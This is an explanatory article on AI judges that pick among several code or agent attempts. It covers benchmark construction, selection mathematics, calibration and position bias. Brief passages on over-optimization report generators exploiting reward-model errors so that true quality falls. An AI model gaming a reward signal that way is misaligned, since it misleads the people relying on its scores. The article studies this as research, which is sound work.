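# Benchmarks of AI judges on code and agent runs, and whether their scores predict better selection

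## How judges are used to pick one attempt from several

An AI judge is a model that evaluates another model's output. In software work, that output is usually a program or an agent run. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a shell or a browser, and a run is the full record of what it observed, reasoned and did. A benchmark for judges is a collection of programs and runs that its makers have already labeled correct or incorrect, and a judge scores well if it can tell which are which. Much of the interest in these benchmarks comes from systems that make several attempts at the same task and use a judge to pick which one the user gets.

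### Why systems make several attempts

Language models sample each token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution, so repeated attempts at a task usually differ. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, ten independent attempts have about a 90% chance of including at least one solution.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues that an agent has to fix by editing the code. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model of that year, solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one attempt was right for 56% of them, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved more issues than one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and cost less, about $11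 compared with $51. By October 2026, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) described sampling many candidates and keeping one as standard practice.

Extra attempts help less than they would if all tasks were equally hard. In data that Iyengar analysed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average problem from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, 27% of the time. If it had that success rate on every problem, ten attempts would include at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

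To get the 56% figure, Brown and colleagues identified successful attempts by running the benchmark's own unit tests, small programs that execute the code and check its behaviour. A developer with a new bug report doesn't have these tests. On MATH, Brown and colleagues also tried choosing a final answer without a checker. As attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the largest improvement among their selection methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

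### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection means making n attempts and keeping the one the judge ranks highest. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) have a model, called the generator, write ten responses to each task, one by taking the most probable token at every step and nine by random sampling. The judge reads the task and the responses, then either compares the responses two at a time, giving one point to the winner of each comparison, or rates each on a scale from 1 to 5. The response with the most points or the highest rating becomes the system's answer. The experimenters grade the answer only after it has been selected, to check whether the judge chose well. For code, they grade it by running the tests. The procedure for agents is the same, except that each candidate is a whole run and the system submits the result of the run it keeps.

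When reliable tests exist and run quickly, a system can run every candidate and keep one that passes. Often there are no such tests. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 42 studies of language models as judges in software engineering, points out that someone has to write a comprehensive test suite and set up an environment in which the code will run. In a survey that paper cites, 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human review is problematic, mainly because of the time, expertise and money it takes. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing tests from real GitHub repositories are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue. For web agents, the usual check is a hand-written rule, which may reject a valid result. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that was asked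 to find a listing for a phone and found a valid one that differed from the one the rule expected.

In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) found that running full test suites on competitive programming problems processed about 3 programs per second. A small judge that read the programs without running them processed more than 22 per second on hardware of roughly equal cost, but its choices were much less accurate.

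### Prompted models, reward models and critics

The quickest way to get a judge is to prompt a general-purpose language model. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, give the model a task, two agent runs and a list of criteria, and ask it to score each run from 1 to 20, where 10 means borderline. Such a judge needs no training, but whole-number scores are coarse. On Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, an ordinary prompted judge gave both runs the same score in 26.7% of comparisons. To avoid ties, they average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. A model that puts 40% on a score of 4 and 60% on a score of 5 then yields 4.6 instead of 5. This eliminated the ties in their test.

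A reward model is a judge that developers train to output a number for the quality of a response. The training data are typically pairs in which one response is known to be better. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that response 1 beats response 2 is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers the reward model outputs. Training adjusts the model until the better response in each pair tends to get the higher number. For code, Orlanski and colleagues form each pair from a program that passes all its tests and one that does not. Only the difference between r₁ and r₂ enters the formula, so the pairs teach the model an order and leave the absolute level of its scores open.

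Shum and colleagues train a language model to read an agent run and answer with a single token, YES or NO. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. If the model gives 60% to YES and 20% to NO, the score is 0.75.

A critic also explains what is wrong with an attempt. For example, *SWE-Critix* (2026) judges coding-agent runs and writes out its reasoning before deciding whether each run resolved the issue. Its training starts with a stronger model's comparisons of a successful and a failed run on the same issue, then continues on a much larger set of runs without written analysis, using unit test results as the reward. A person can inspect a critic's explanation, and the generator can use it to revise an attempt. But a correct verdict may come with a wrong explanation, so the explanations need to be tested separately.

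### Three forms of the question

He et al. distinguish pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging. In pointwise judging, the judge sees each attempt alone and gives it a score or a yes/no verdict. Judging ten attempts takes ten calls to the judge, and the system can reject all ten if none scores well enough.

Pairwise judging presents two attempts and asks which is better. The judge doesn't have to keep a consistent scale across attempts, but the number of pairs, n(n−1)/2, grows quickly, from 45 for ten attempts to 190 for twenty. Kwok and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by comparing every attempt with only a few front-runners after a short opening round. Their formula gives 74 comparisons for twenty attempts and three front-runners. Pairwise judges can also show position bias, meaning that their verdict changes only because the attempts appear in a different order. *CodeJudgeBench*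 (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of pairwise judging on coding tasks, therefore shows every pair in both orders and averages the results.

The judge can also see all the attempts at once and pick the best. This takes a single call, but the input can be very long when the attempts are agent runs. None of the judges Zhou and colleagues tested could rank several responses directly, so the researchers built their rankings from pairs and single ratings. A judge that must choose from a pair or a list will name a winner even when every candidate is wrong.

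### The measures, on five programs

In a made-up example, a generator writes five programs for one problem, and a pointwise judge scores each from 0 to 1 without running it. The system accepts any program that scores at least 0.5.

| Program | In truth | Judge's score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.8 | accept |
| B | incorrect | 0.9 | accept |
| C | correct | 0.6 | accept |
| D | incorrect | 0.3 | reject |
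| E | incorrect | 0.2 | reject |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the judge ranks the correct program higher. If programs A and C are correct and B, D and E are incorrect, there are six such pairs. A judge that ranks A and C above D and E but below B gets four of the six right, or 67%. Random guessing would average 50%.

List accuracy is the share of candidate lists in which the judge picks the correct response. Malik and colleagues use lists of one correct and three incorrect responses, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. The five programs yield two such lists: A with B, D and E, and C with B, D and E. The judge gives the incorrect program B the highest score in both lists, so its list accuracy is zero, even though B's inflated score makes it wrong on only two of the six pairs.

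Precision is the share of accepted attempts that are correct, here two of three, or 67%. Recall is the share of correct attempts that the judge accepts, here both, or 100%. The false positive rate is the share of incorrect attempts that the judge accepts, here one of three, or 33%. All three measures depend on the threshold. Raising it to 0.7 would make the judge reject C, which is correct, so precision and recall would both fall to 50% while the false positive rate would not change. Precision also depends on how often the generator is correct. If only 10 of 100 programs were correct, a judge with the original recall and false positive rate would accept those 10 and 30 incorrect ones, so its precision would be 25%.

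AUC, short for area under the curve, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a random correct attempt gets a higher score than a random incorrect one, with ties counted as half. For a single task, AUC equals pairwise accuracy, so it is again 67%. The two differ when a benchmark pools attempts from many tasks, because AUC can then also compare a correct attempt at an easy task with an incorrect attempt at a hard one. Best-of-n selection only compares attempts at the same task. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues that people have checked, Iyengar found an AUC of 0.79 for pooled scores but 0.75 within tasks.

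Calibration is how closely a judge's stated probabilities match the observed frequency of success. Shum and colleagues give the example of attempts that score 0.9 but are correct only 60% of the time. To measure it, researchers group attempts with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share that is correct. Programs A, B and C average 0.77 and two of the three are correct, a gap of 0.10. Programs D and E average 0.25 and neither is correct, a gap of 0.25. Weighting each gap by the size of its group gives an expected calibration error of 0.16, where zero would be perfect. Squaring every score would change this error but not the ranking. Best-of-n selection uses only the ranking, so poor calibration within a task does not harm it. Calibration does matter when a system has to decide whether any attempt is good enough to submit.

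### The oracle and the headroom

Single-attempt success is the share of attempts that are correct, which is 40% for the five programs. Picking at random would do equally well on average. The oracle is an ideal selector that picks a correct attempt whenever one exists, so no judge can have a higher success rate. It would succeed on this problem. The headroom is the oracle's success rate minus single-attempt success, here 60 percentage points. The judge in the example picks program B and fails, so on this problem it does worse than random picking would on average.

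The ceiling rises with the number of attempts. If the generator had produced only two of the five programs, three of the ten possible pairs would contain no correct program, so the oracle would succeed 70% of the time. Brown and colleagues use the same counting to estimate coverage, their term for the oracle's success rate. If c of N attempts are correct, the chance that a random k of them include a correct one is 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Coding benchmarks report the average of this chance over tasks as pass@k.

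Kwok and colleagues took five runs per task from GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench V2 and used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Single-attempt success was 83.1% and the oracle reached 92.1%, a headroom of 9.0 points. The judge's picks were right for 86.5% of tasks, a gain of 3.4 points, or 38% of the headroom. Zhou and colleagues report a similar ratio, called normalized helpfulness. Their baseline is the response the generator produces by always choosing the most probable token, and the ratio is negative when the judge's picks do worse than that baseline.

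The choice of which tasks to count can make a judge look better than it is. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of evidence on how to divide computing resources, separates coverage from the accuracy of the returned answer and from the accuracy of selection on tasks where a correct candidate exists. On that last measure the Terminal-Bench judge scores 94%, but a random pick from the same runs would score 90%, because on many tasks most of the runs were correct.

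Someone choosing a judge from a benchmark's leaderboard therefore needs to know how accurately judges tell correct programs and successful agent runs from failed ones, and whether the attempts a higher-scoring judge keeps are more often correct.

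## What a judge's accuracy implies for selection, in theory

When a system makes ten attempts per task, two judges with the same pairwise accuracy can differ by 17 percentage points in how often their final pick is correct, and a short calculation shows why.

### A judge with two error rates

Suppose every attempt at a task is correct with probability p, independently of the others. A pointwise judge accepts a correct attempt with probability t (its recall) and an incorrect one with probability f (its false positive rate). The system makes n attempts and submits one at random from those the judge accepts. If the judge rejects them all, the system submits one of the n at random.

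An attempt is correct and accepted with probability pt, and incorrect but accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The chance that the judge accepts an attempt is therefore

a = pt + (1 − p)f

An accepted attempt is correct with probability pt/a, which is the judge's precision. The judge accepts at least one of the n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. When it accepts none, the system submits a rejected attempt, which is correct with probability p(1 − t)/(1 − a). Adding the two cases gives

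success = [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ] · pt/a + (1 − a)ⁿ · p(1 − t)/(1 − a)

With one attempt this reduces to p, since the judge has nothing to choose from. As n grows, (1 − a)ⁿ approaches zero and success approaches its upper limit, the precision pt/a.

Iyengar proves the same formula without its second term, because in his version the system submits nothing when the judge rejects everything. That choice matters when there are few attempts. With a single agent run per issue on SWE-bench Verified, submitting only runs that the judge scored at 0.5 or more lowered success from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and there was no second run to submit instead.

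Suppose a generator is correct 30% of the time and two judges assess its attempts. Judge A accepts 80% of correct attempts and 20% of incorrect ones. Judge B is stricter and accepts 65% of correct attempts and 5% of incorrect ones. If a judge gets half credit for a pair when it gives both attempts the same verdict, its pairwise accuracy is (1 + t − f)/2, where t and f are the shares of correct and incorrect attempts it accepts. Both judges therefore have a pairwise accuracy of 80%. The success rates below are calculated from the formula, not measured.

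| Attempts | Judge A | Judge B | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 42.6% | 51.0% |
| 5 | 58.3% | 65.5% | 83.2% |
| 10 | 62.7% | 79.6% | 97.2% |
| 20 | 63.2% | 84.4% | 99.9% |
| No limit | 63.2% | 84.8% | 100% |

With two attempts, the judges give the same success rate because there is only one pair to compare. That rate is p² plus 2p(1 − p) times the pairwise accuracy, whatever the judge's two error rates are. With three or more attempts, their success rates differ because a larger pool gives the judge more chances to accept an incorrect attempt.

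Pairwise accuracy depends on the difference between t and f, while the ceiling depends on their ratio. The odds that an accepted attempt is correct are p/(1 − p) multiplied by t/f, and t/f is 4 for judge A and 13 for judge B. A third judge that accepts 95% of correct attempts and 25% of incorrect ones has a pairwise accuracy of 85%, higher than A's or B's. But its ratio is only 3.8, so with ten attempts it succeeds 61.8% of the time, less often than the other two. A leaderboard of pairwise accuracy would rank this judge first, which would be the right order for a system that makes two attempts per task but not for one that makes ten.

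Lowering the false positive rate without losing recall always helps. *T1* (2025), a paper on giving small models tools for checking answers, proves this for a generator that is right half the time and any n of two or more. Developers usually have to raise the acceptance threshold to lower the false positive rate, which also lowers recall, and the best threshold depends on n. Iyengar's planning method, which fits the formula to a small labeled sample, used no judge for one agent run, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. He also shows that false positives reduce the success rate by at most n times f. For a judge that accepts one incorrect attempt in a thousand, the reduction over ten attempts is therefore at most one percentage point, but the bound is no help for a judge like A.

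### Repeated attempts against imperfect tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) uses this ceiling to argue that repeated attempts can't always make a cheap, weak model match a strong one. Some developers had hoped the weak model could do so by generating programs until one passed the unit tests. But if the tests let some incorrect programs through, its success rate can't exceed the share of its passing programs that are correct. If a strong model is right more often than that on a single attempt, the weak one can't catch up on any budget.

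To see how often this happens, they used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. They treated the original tests as the judge and used much larger test suites for the same problems to determine which programs were correct. Programs that passed the original tests failed the larger suites more often when they came from weaker models, and several models could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The poorest test suites accounted for most of the effect. The tests in this setup never rejected a correct program, so the ceilings come from false positives alone.

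They then asked how many attempts are worth making if submitting a wrong program does harm. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one lost a fixed number of points, and giving up scored zero. With a four-point penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models they tested. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts. Without a penalty, further attempts never lower the score in this setup, so more attempts can hurt only if a wrong submission scores worse than none.

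The risk of accepting an incorrect program increases with each attempt because a rejection is evidence that the task is hard. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy tasks make up 58% of the set. Llama solves easy tasks on 87% of attempts and hard tasks on 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of incorrect ones. The first attempt therefore has a 56% chance of producing a correct program and an 11% chance of producing an incorrect one that passes. One rejection cuts the probability that the task is easy from 58% to 17%. After two rejections, the third attempt is more likely to produce an incorrect program that passes (21%) than a correct one (15%).

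Iyengar repeated the comparison of models in 2026 and found an apparently opposite pattern. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the incorrect programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Both results can hold because Iyengar counts false positives as a share of all incorrect programs, while Stroebl and colleagues count them as a share of all programs that pass. If GPT-4o were right 90% of the time and Vicuna 10%, GPT-4o would write far fewer incorrect programs, though each would be more likely to pass. About 3% of GPT-4o's passing programs would then be wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna's.

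A judge's false positive rate measured on one generator's mistakes may not hold for another's. If the judge gives scores, resetting the passing threshold for each generator can partly fix this, but unit tests have no threshold to reset. Iyengar examined 19 reward models on mathematics problems. At a fixed threshold, 16 of them passed more wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama than from the 8-billion one. After he reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did.

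### The highest-scoring wrong attempts

Most systems keep the attempt with the highest score instead of a random accepted one. A correct attempt with score y then wins if the other n − 1 attempts all score lower. If H(y) is the share of all attempts that score below y, and no two attempts tie, the success rate is

n · p · average of H(y)ⁿ⁻¹ over correct attempts

With many attempts, H(y)ⁿ⁻¹ is close to zero unless y is near the top of the range. Iyengar proves that the success rate therefore approaches the share of the highest-scoring attempts that are correct. How well the judge sorts lower-scoring attempts stops mattering.

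A made-up judge with three possible scores shows how success can fall as n rises. The generator is again correct 30% of the time. The judge gives 80% of correct attempts a high score and the rest a low score. It gives 88% of incorrect attempts a low score, 10% a high score, and the 2% that contain something it badly overrates a very high score. The system picks at random among attempts tied for the top score. This judge's pairwise accuracy is 83%, better than that of A or B, and the overrated attempts lower it by only 2 points. Success climbs from 30% with one attempt to 66% with ten, then drops to 58% with twenty and 19% with a hundred. Overrated attempts make up just 1.4% of the total, but a batch of a hundred contains at least one about three times in four, and the system then always picks one.

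This fall in the success rate is called over-optimization. A judge's score is a stand-in for correctness, and the harder a system searches for a high score, the more often it finds attempts on which the two disagree. Stroebl and colleagues distinguish over-optimization from their own ceiling and cite Gao and colleagues (2022), who analysed how optimizing against a reward model can make true performance worse. On a single task, a judge that only accepts or rejects cannot cause such a fall as long as it is more likely to accept a correct attempt than an incorrect one. The success rate levels off at the judge's precision. It can fall only if the share of correct attempts is lower at the top of the score range than further down.

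Theoretical work has since looked for conditions under which this happens. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes an analysis that assumes a limit on the judge's average squared error on each prompt. Even then, the quality of the chosen response may stop improving as n grows if the generator rarely produces good responses, and the analysis proposes a form of rejection sampling as a remedy. In the paper's own result, the generator's coverage of good responses and the judge's ROC curve, which plots t against f as the threshold moves, together determine how far a selection method falls short of the best possible one. Neither a single point on that curve nor the area under it is enough to determine this gap.

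The reliability of a judge's highest scores has to be measured for each kind of task. Iyengar examined scores from Weaver, which combines many weak judges. Picking the highest-scoring answer gave a correct result on 86–93% of MATH-500 mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for selection by accept/reject verdicts from language models. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, picking the highest-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for selection using a single accept/reject verdict per answer. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) accordingly reports AUC and best-of-n accuracy separately and treats best-of-n accuracy as the main measure of selection.

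### Where the simple model breaks down

The formula treats the judge's errors as independent, but wrong attempts at a task often share one mistake, and a judge that misses it once will probably miss it every time. Suppose judge A accepts every incorrect attempt on 20% of tasks and none on the rest. Its average false positive rate is still 20% and its pairwise accuracy still 80%. With ten attempts, it now succeeds on 80% of tasks overall instead of 63%. But on the tasks where it misses the mistake, it succeeds only 26% of the time, which is worse than a random pick, and more attempts won't help. A benchmark that reports only the average false positive rate cannot distinguish this judge from one whose errors are independent.

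Asking more judges does not always help, because different models tend to miss the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. He compared a single verdict with the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge. On MATH-500, the majority accepted 95.5% of correct answers instead of 93.1%, but also 53.4% of wrong ones instead of 50.7%. The ratio t/f fell slightly, and success hardly changed. On GPQA, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and success rose by 4.8 points with 64 attempts.

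Problems also differ in difficulty. If the generator is correct 60% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, its average is still 30%. With ten attempts, judge A would then succeed on 42.8% of all tasks and judge B on 47.4%, so the difference between them shrinks from 17 points to less than 5. In the extreme case, the generator always solves 30% of tasks and never solves the others. Every judge then gets 30%, because no task offers a choice between a correct and an incorrect attempt. Real benchmarks contain many tasks of this kind. Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, 67 were each solved by fewer than 5% of the 175 agent systems whose results Iyengar collected, and 26 of those 67 were solved by none.

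Judges' error rates also vary with difficulty. On GPQA, Iyengar's formula used average error rates to predict a gain of 10 points from nine verdicts with 64 attempts, about twice the real gain. Using each question's own rates lowered the prediction to 4.6 points. For agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, where the judge was more lenient on easy issues, letting the rates differ by issue halved the error of his forecasts, from 5.4 to 2.7 points. His model was less accurate when the system kept the highest-scoring run, missing by 3.3 points on average, while a curve fitted to the first few runs missed by 1.6. The theory explains why judges with equal accuracy can select differently, but it does not yet reliably forecast how well keeping the highest-scoring run, the most common selection method, will work.

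### Perfect accuracy, for selection and for training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-n selection. If the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly, the candidate it scores highest is always the best of the n, so no other selector can do better with the same candidates. The proof requires every pair to be ranked correctly, including pairs with responses that the generator rarely writes. Below 100% accuracy, a more accurate judge does not always select better, and the 85% judge above is a counterexample.

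Razin and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning, in which a reward model's scores are used to train the generator. There, even a perfectly accurate reward model can train the generator slowly. Training changes the generator less when its likely responses get similar scores, and a reward model can rank those responses correctly while scoring them almost equally. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance of these scores, called reward variance, raised to the power −1/3. A thousandfold cut in variance thus makes this lower bound ten times longer. They also prove that an almost completely inaccurate reward model can train a generator faster than a perfectly accurate one, if it gives a much higher score to one good response.

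An experiment with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, treated another reward model's scores as the truth and compressed them without changing their order. Training with these perfectly accurate scores, which were now close together, improved the generator more slowly than training with reward models that ranked only 59–66% of its response pairs correctly. The less accurate models' advantage may not last, because with long enough training the generator starts to exploit their errors and its true quality can fall.

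Best-of-n selection would pick the same attempts with the compressed scores as with the originals. Razin and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Wen and colleagues, in which training with more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce better generators. Low reward variance could explain such a result, but not a failure to pick the best of n attempts.

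## Tests of whether judges can tell correct programs from incorrect ones

CodeJudgeBench contains 5,352 pairs of responses to coding tasks, with one correct and one incorrect response in each pair. In the 2025 preprint, the best of 26 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked the correct response 82% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Nine judges scored below 60%.

### Earlier tests and why they became too easy

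*CodeJudge-Eval* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which first circulated in 2024, gave a model a programming problem and one finished program and asked for a verdict on the program. In one example, a model called a wrong solution correct even though it had already solved the same problem itself.

JudgeBench, also from 2024, covers knowledge, reasoning and mathematics as well as coding. Each item pairs a correct response with an incorrect one. When it came out, strong models such as GPT-4o did only slightly better overall than random guessing. Jiang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to perfect on it by the following year.

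This is partly because judges improved and partly because the material was easy. The responses in the earlier benchmarks often came from weaker models such as GPT-4o, whose mistakes are easier to spot. Several code-specific benchmarks used HumanEval and MBPP, whose problems need only simple algorithms. When Jiang and colleagues ran the same judges on code-generation pairs from earlier benchmarks and from their own, every judge scored much lower on theirs.

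Studies of judges in software engineering had also been small, often comparing judges with people on only a few hundred samples, according to He and colleagues. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) was larger. It had eight language models judge the correctness of 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, written by people or by the same eight models. Even the best judge was often wrong.

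### The construction of CodeJudgeBench

Jiang and colleagues took their problems from LiveCodeBench, which collects programming-contest problems as LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces publish them. New problems are less likely to be in a model's training data. The version they used has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025, so judges trained since then may well have seen some of them.

For the code-generation pairs, Jiang and colleagues had a model write several programs for each problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of LiveCodeBench's unit tests. They then picked one correct and one incorrect program at random, dropping any problem where the programs were all correct or all incorrect. They did this with seven models, including Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so one problem can appear in several of the 2,103 pairs.

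The 2,409 repair pairs start from the incorrect programs. A generator receives one of these programs with the error message from the failed tests and writes several repairs, which the researchers test and pair in the same way. The judge sees the faulty program, its error message and the two repairs, so it has some information from running code.

In the remaining 840 pairs, the judge compares two test cases. Each consists of an input and the generator's prediction, based on the problem statement, of the output a correct program should produce. The researchers compare each prediction with the known answer. The two tests in a pair have different inputs, so the judge has to work out the right output for at least one of them.

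The code-generation pairs are relevant to selection because they come only from problems that the generator sometimes solved and sometimes failed. But they don't measure a judge's false positive rate, which matters more as the number of attempts grows.

Benchmark makers can also produce faulty programs on purpose. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (2025) describes a benchmark in which language models alter programs in controlled steps, using up to 100 tasks from each of four difficult coding benchmarks. This gives the makers more control over the errors, but the altered programs may not contain the mistakes a generator makes when trying to solve the task. Pairs of a generator's own attempts are closer to what a judge will face when selecting programs.

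### What the 26 judges scored

In the preprint, each of the 17 reasoning models had a higher average accuracy over the three tasks than any of the other nine judges. Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Their averages ranged from 62.6% to 82.1%, compared with 52.9% to 59.1% for the other judges.

| Judge | Reasoning model | Code generation | Repair | Test cases | Average |
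|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | yes | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| RM-R1-32B | yes | 65.8% | 63.9% | 58.2% | 62.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| Self-Taught-70B | no | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 56.4% |
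| AceCodeRM-32B | no | 57.8% | 51.5% | 56.6% | 55.3% |

Reasoning mattered more than model size. Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, beat Self-Taught-70B, a model almost nine times as large that Meta trained specifically to judge.

Training a model as a judge did not reliably help either. RM-R1-32B, a judge trained from the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, averaged about five points less than that model's 67.7%. Jiang and colleagues think this is probably because training data for judges contains too little code and mostly reflects general human preferences. But a shortage of code cannot explain why the smaller version of AceCodeRM, a reward model trained on 89,000 pairs of good and bad programs, preferred the incorrect repair in 54% of repair pairs.

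All these judges date from mid-2025 or earlier, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82% shows what a leading model could do then. The best judges of October 2026 may score quite differently. The comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models is also less useful for choosing a judge today than it was in 2025, because most of the non-reasoning models in the table are older or smaller. It does show that training a judge on preferences does not replace working through the code.

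### What a "hard" pair is

Jiang and colleagues gave the pairs to some of the strongest judges and labeled each pair easy, medium or hard by the share of those judges that got it right, not by the difficulty of the programming problem. The hard pairs are ones that strong judges tended to get wrong.

On hard code-generation pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.2% and Claude 4 Sonnet 56.3%. Twenty-one of the 26 judges scored below 50%, worse than random guessing. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B judged 95.2% of the easy pairs correctly but only 36.6% of the hard ones. AceCodeRM-7B, one of the weakest judges overall, scored 50.7%, ahead of QwQ-32B at 49.3%.

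This is partly due to how the pairs were labeled. Suppose five judges each guess at random on every pair, and someone labels a pair hard if most of them get it wrong. They would average only 31% on the hard pairs, even though those pairs are no harder than the rest. A sixth judge guessing at random would get 50%. Scores on the hard pairs are therefore biased downward for any judge whose answers were used to label them.

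This can't be the whole explanation, because some weak judges also scored well below 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 43.9% of the hard pairs right and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 43.0%. Only top-performing models were used to set the difficulty levels, so these two were presumably not included. If the strong judges' errors had been random, judges outside that group would have scored about 50%. Their low scores suggest that different models tend to pick the same incorrect programs. Such shared errors make extra attempts and extra judges less useful. Weak unit tests could produce the same pattern, because judges that correctly rejected a faulty program would be marked wrong if the program had passed its tests.

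The difficulty labels also complicate comparisons between tasks. Hard pairs make up 59% of the test-case pairs but about 40% of pairs from the other tasks. This lowers judges' overall scores on test cases, but the explanation is circular, because a task has many hard pairs when strong judges do badly on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate on hard test-case pairs (69.2%) than on hard code-generation pairs (62.2%).

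### Whose programs the judge sees

In one comparison, Jiang and colleagues gave twelve judges only the code from each response and grouped the results by the model that wrote it. The judges averaged 79.5% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69.3% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62.1% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the judges, scored higher on Claude's programs (90.5%) than on its own (72.9%).

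A stronger generator's mistakes may be more subtle. But the choice of problems also contributes, because a problem yields a pair only if the generator solved it in some attempts and failed it in others. Gemini 2.5 Pro always solves many of the easier problems, so those produce no pairs. Its pairs therefore probably come from harder problems than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's do.

To reduce this effect, Jiang and colleagues compared each judge with the other judges on the same generator's programs. Judges still differed in which generator's programs they assessed best. QwQ-32B did relatively well on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while RM-R1-32B did relatively well on those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jiang and colleagues suspect that coding style or formatting also affects verdicts, because these differences would be hard to explain if verdicts depended only on whether the code was correct. Anyone using a judge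 with a particular generator should therefore test it on that generator's programs instead of relying on an average over seven generators.

### The effect of response order

Some judges' accuracy on CodeJudgeBench differed by up to 14 percentage points depending on whether the correct response came first or second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B favoured the later response on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B did better on code generation when the correct program came first, but better on repair when it came second. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy changed least.

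A gap of this size sets a minimum on how often a judge contradicts itself. If a judge is right on 80% of pairs when the correct program comes first and on 66% when it comes second, its average accuracy is 73%. That average doesn't show that, on at least 14% of pairs, the judge must have been right in one order and wrong in the other. On those pairs, it chose the same position both times and so preferred a different program each time. The real share can be higher, because pairs on which it picks the first position both times offset pairs on which it picks the second both times.

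Judges sample their answers, so some contradictions would occur even if the order stayed the same. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the same CodeJudgeBench prompts twice. It repeated its verdict on 91% of repair pairs, 84% of code-generation pairs and 71% of test-case pairs. On hard test-case pairs, it did so 59% of the time, not much above the 50% expected from random guessing. Random changes like these lower accuracy about equally in both orders, so they can't explain a large, consistent gap between the orders.

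Judges also differ in which position they favour, so no fixed order is fair for all of them. On code generation, Qwen3-4B was right on 67.5% of pairs when the correct program came first and 75.4% when it came second. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model specialised in code, the figures were 61.0% and 44.3%.

A system that shows the judge each pair only once gives an advantage to whichever attempt is in the position the judge favours. The system can avoid this by showing each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls. If the two verdicts disagree, the judge has no stable preference, and the system can treat the pair as a tie. Position bias does more harm when an attempt has to win several comparisons, as in Jiang and colleagues' exercise with five candidates per problem.

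### Scoring programs one at a time

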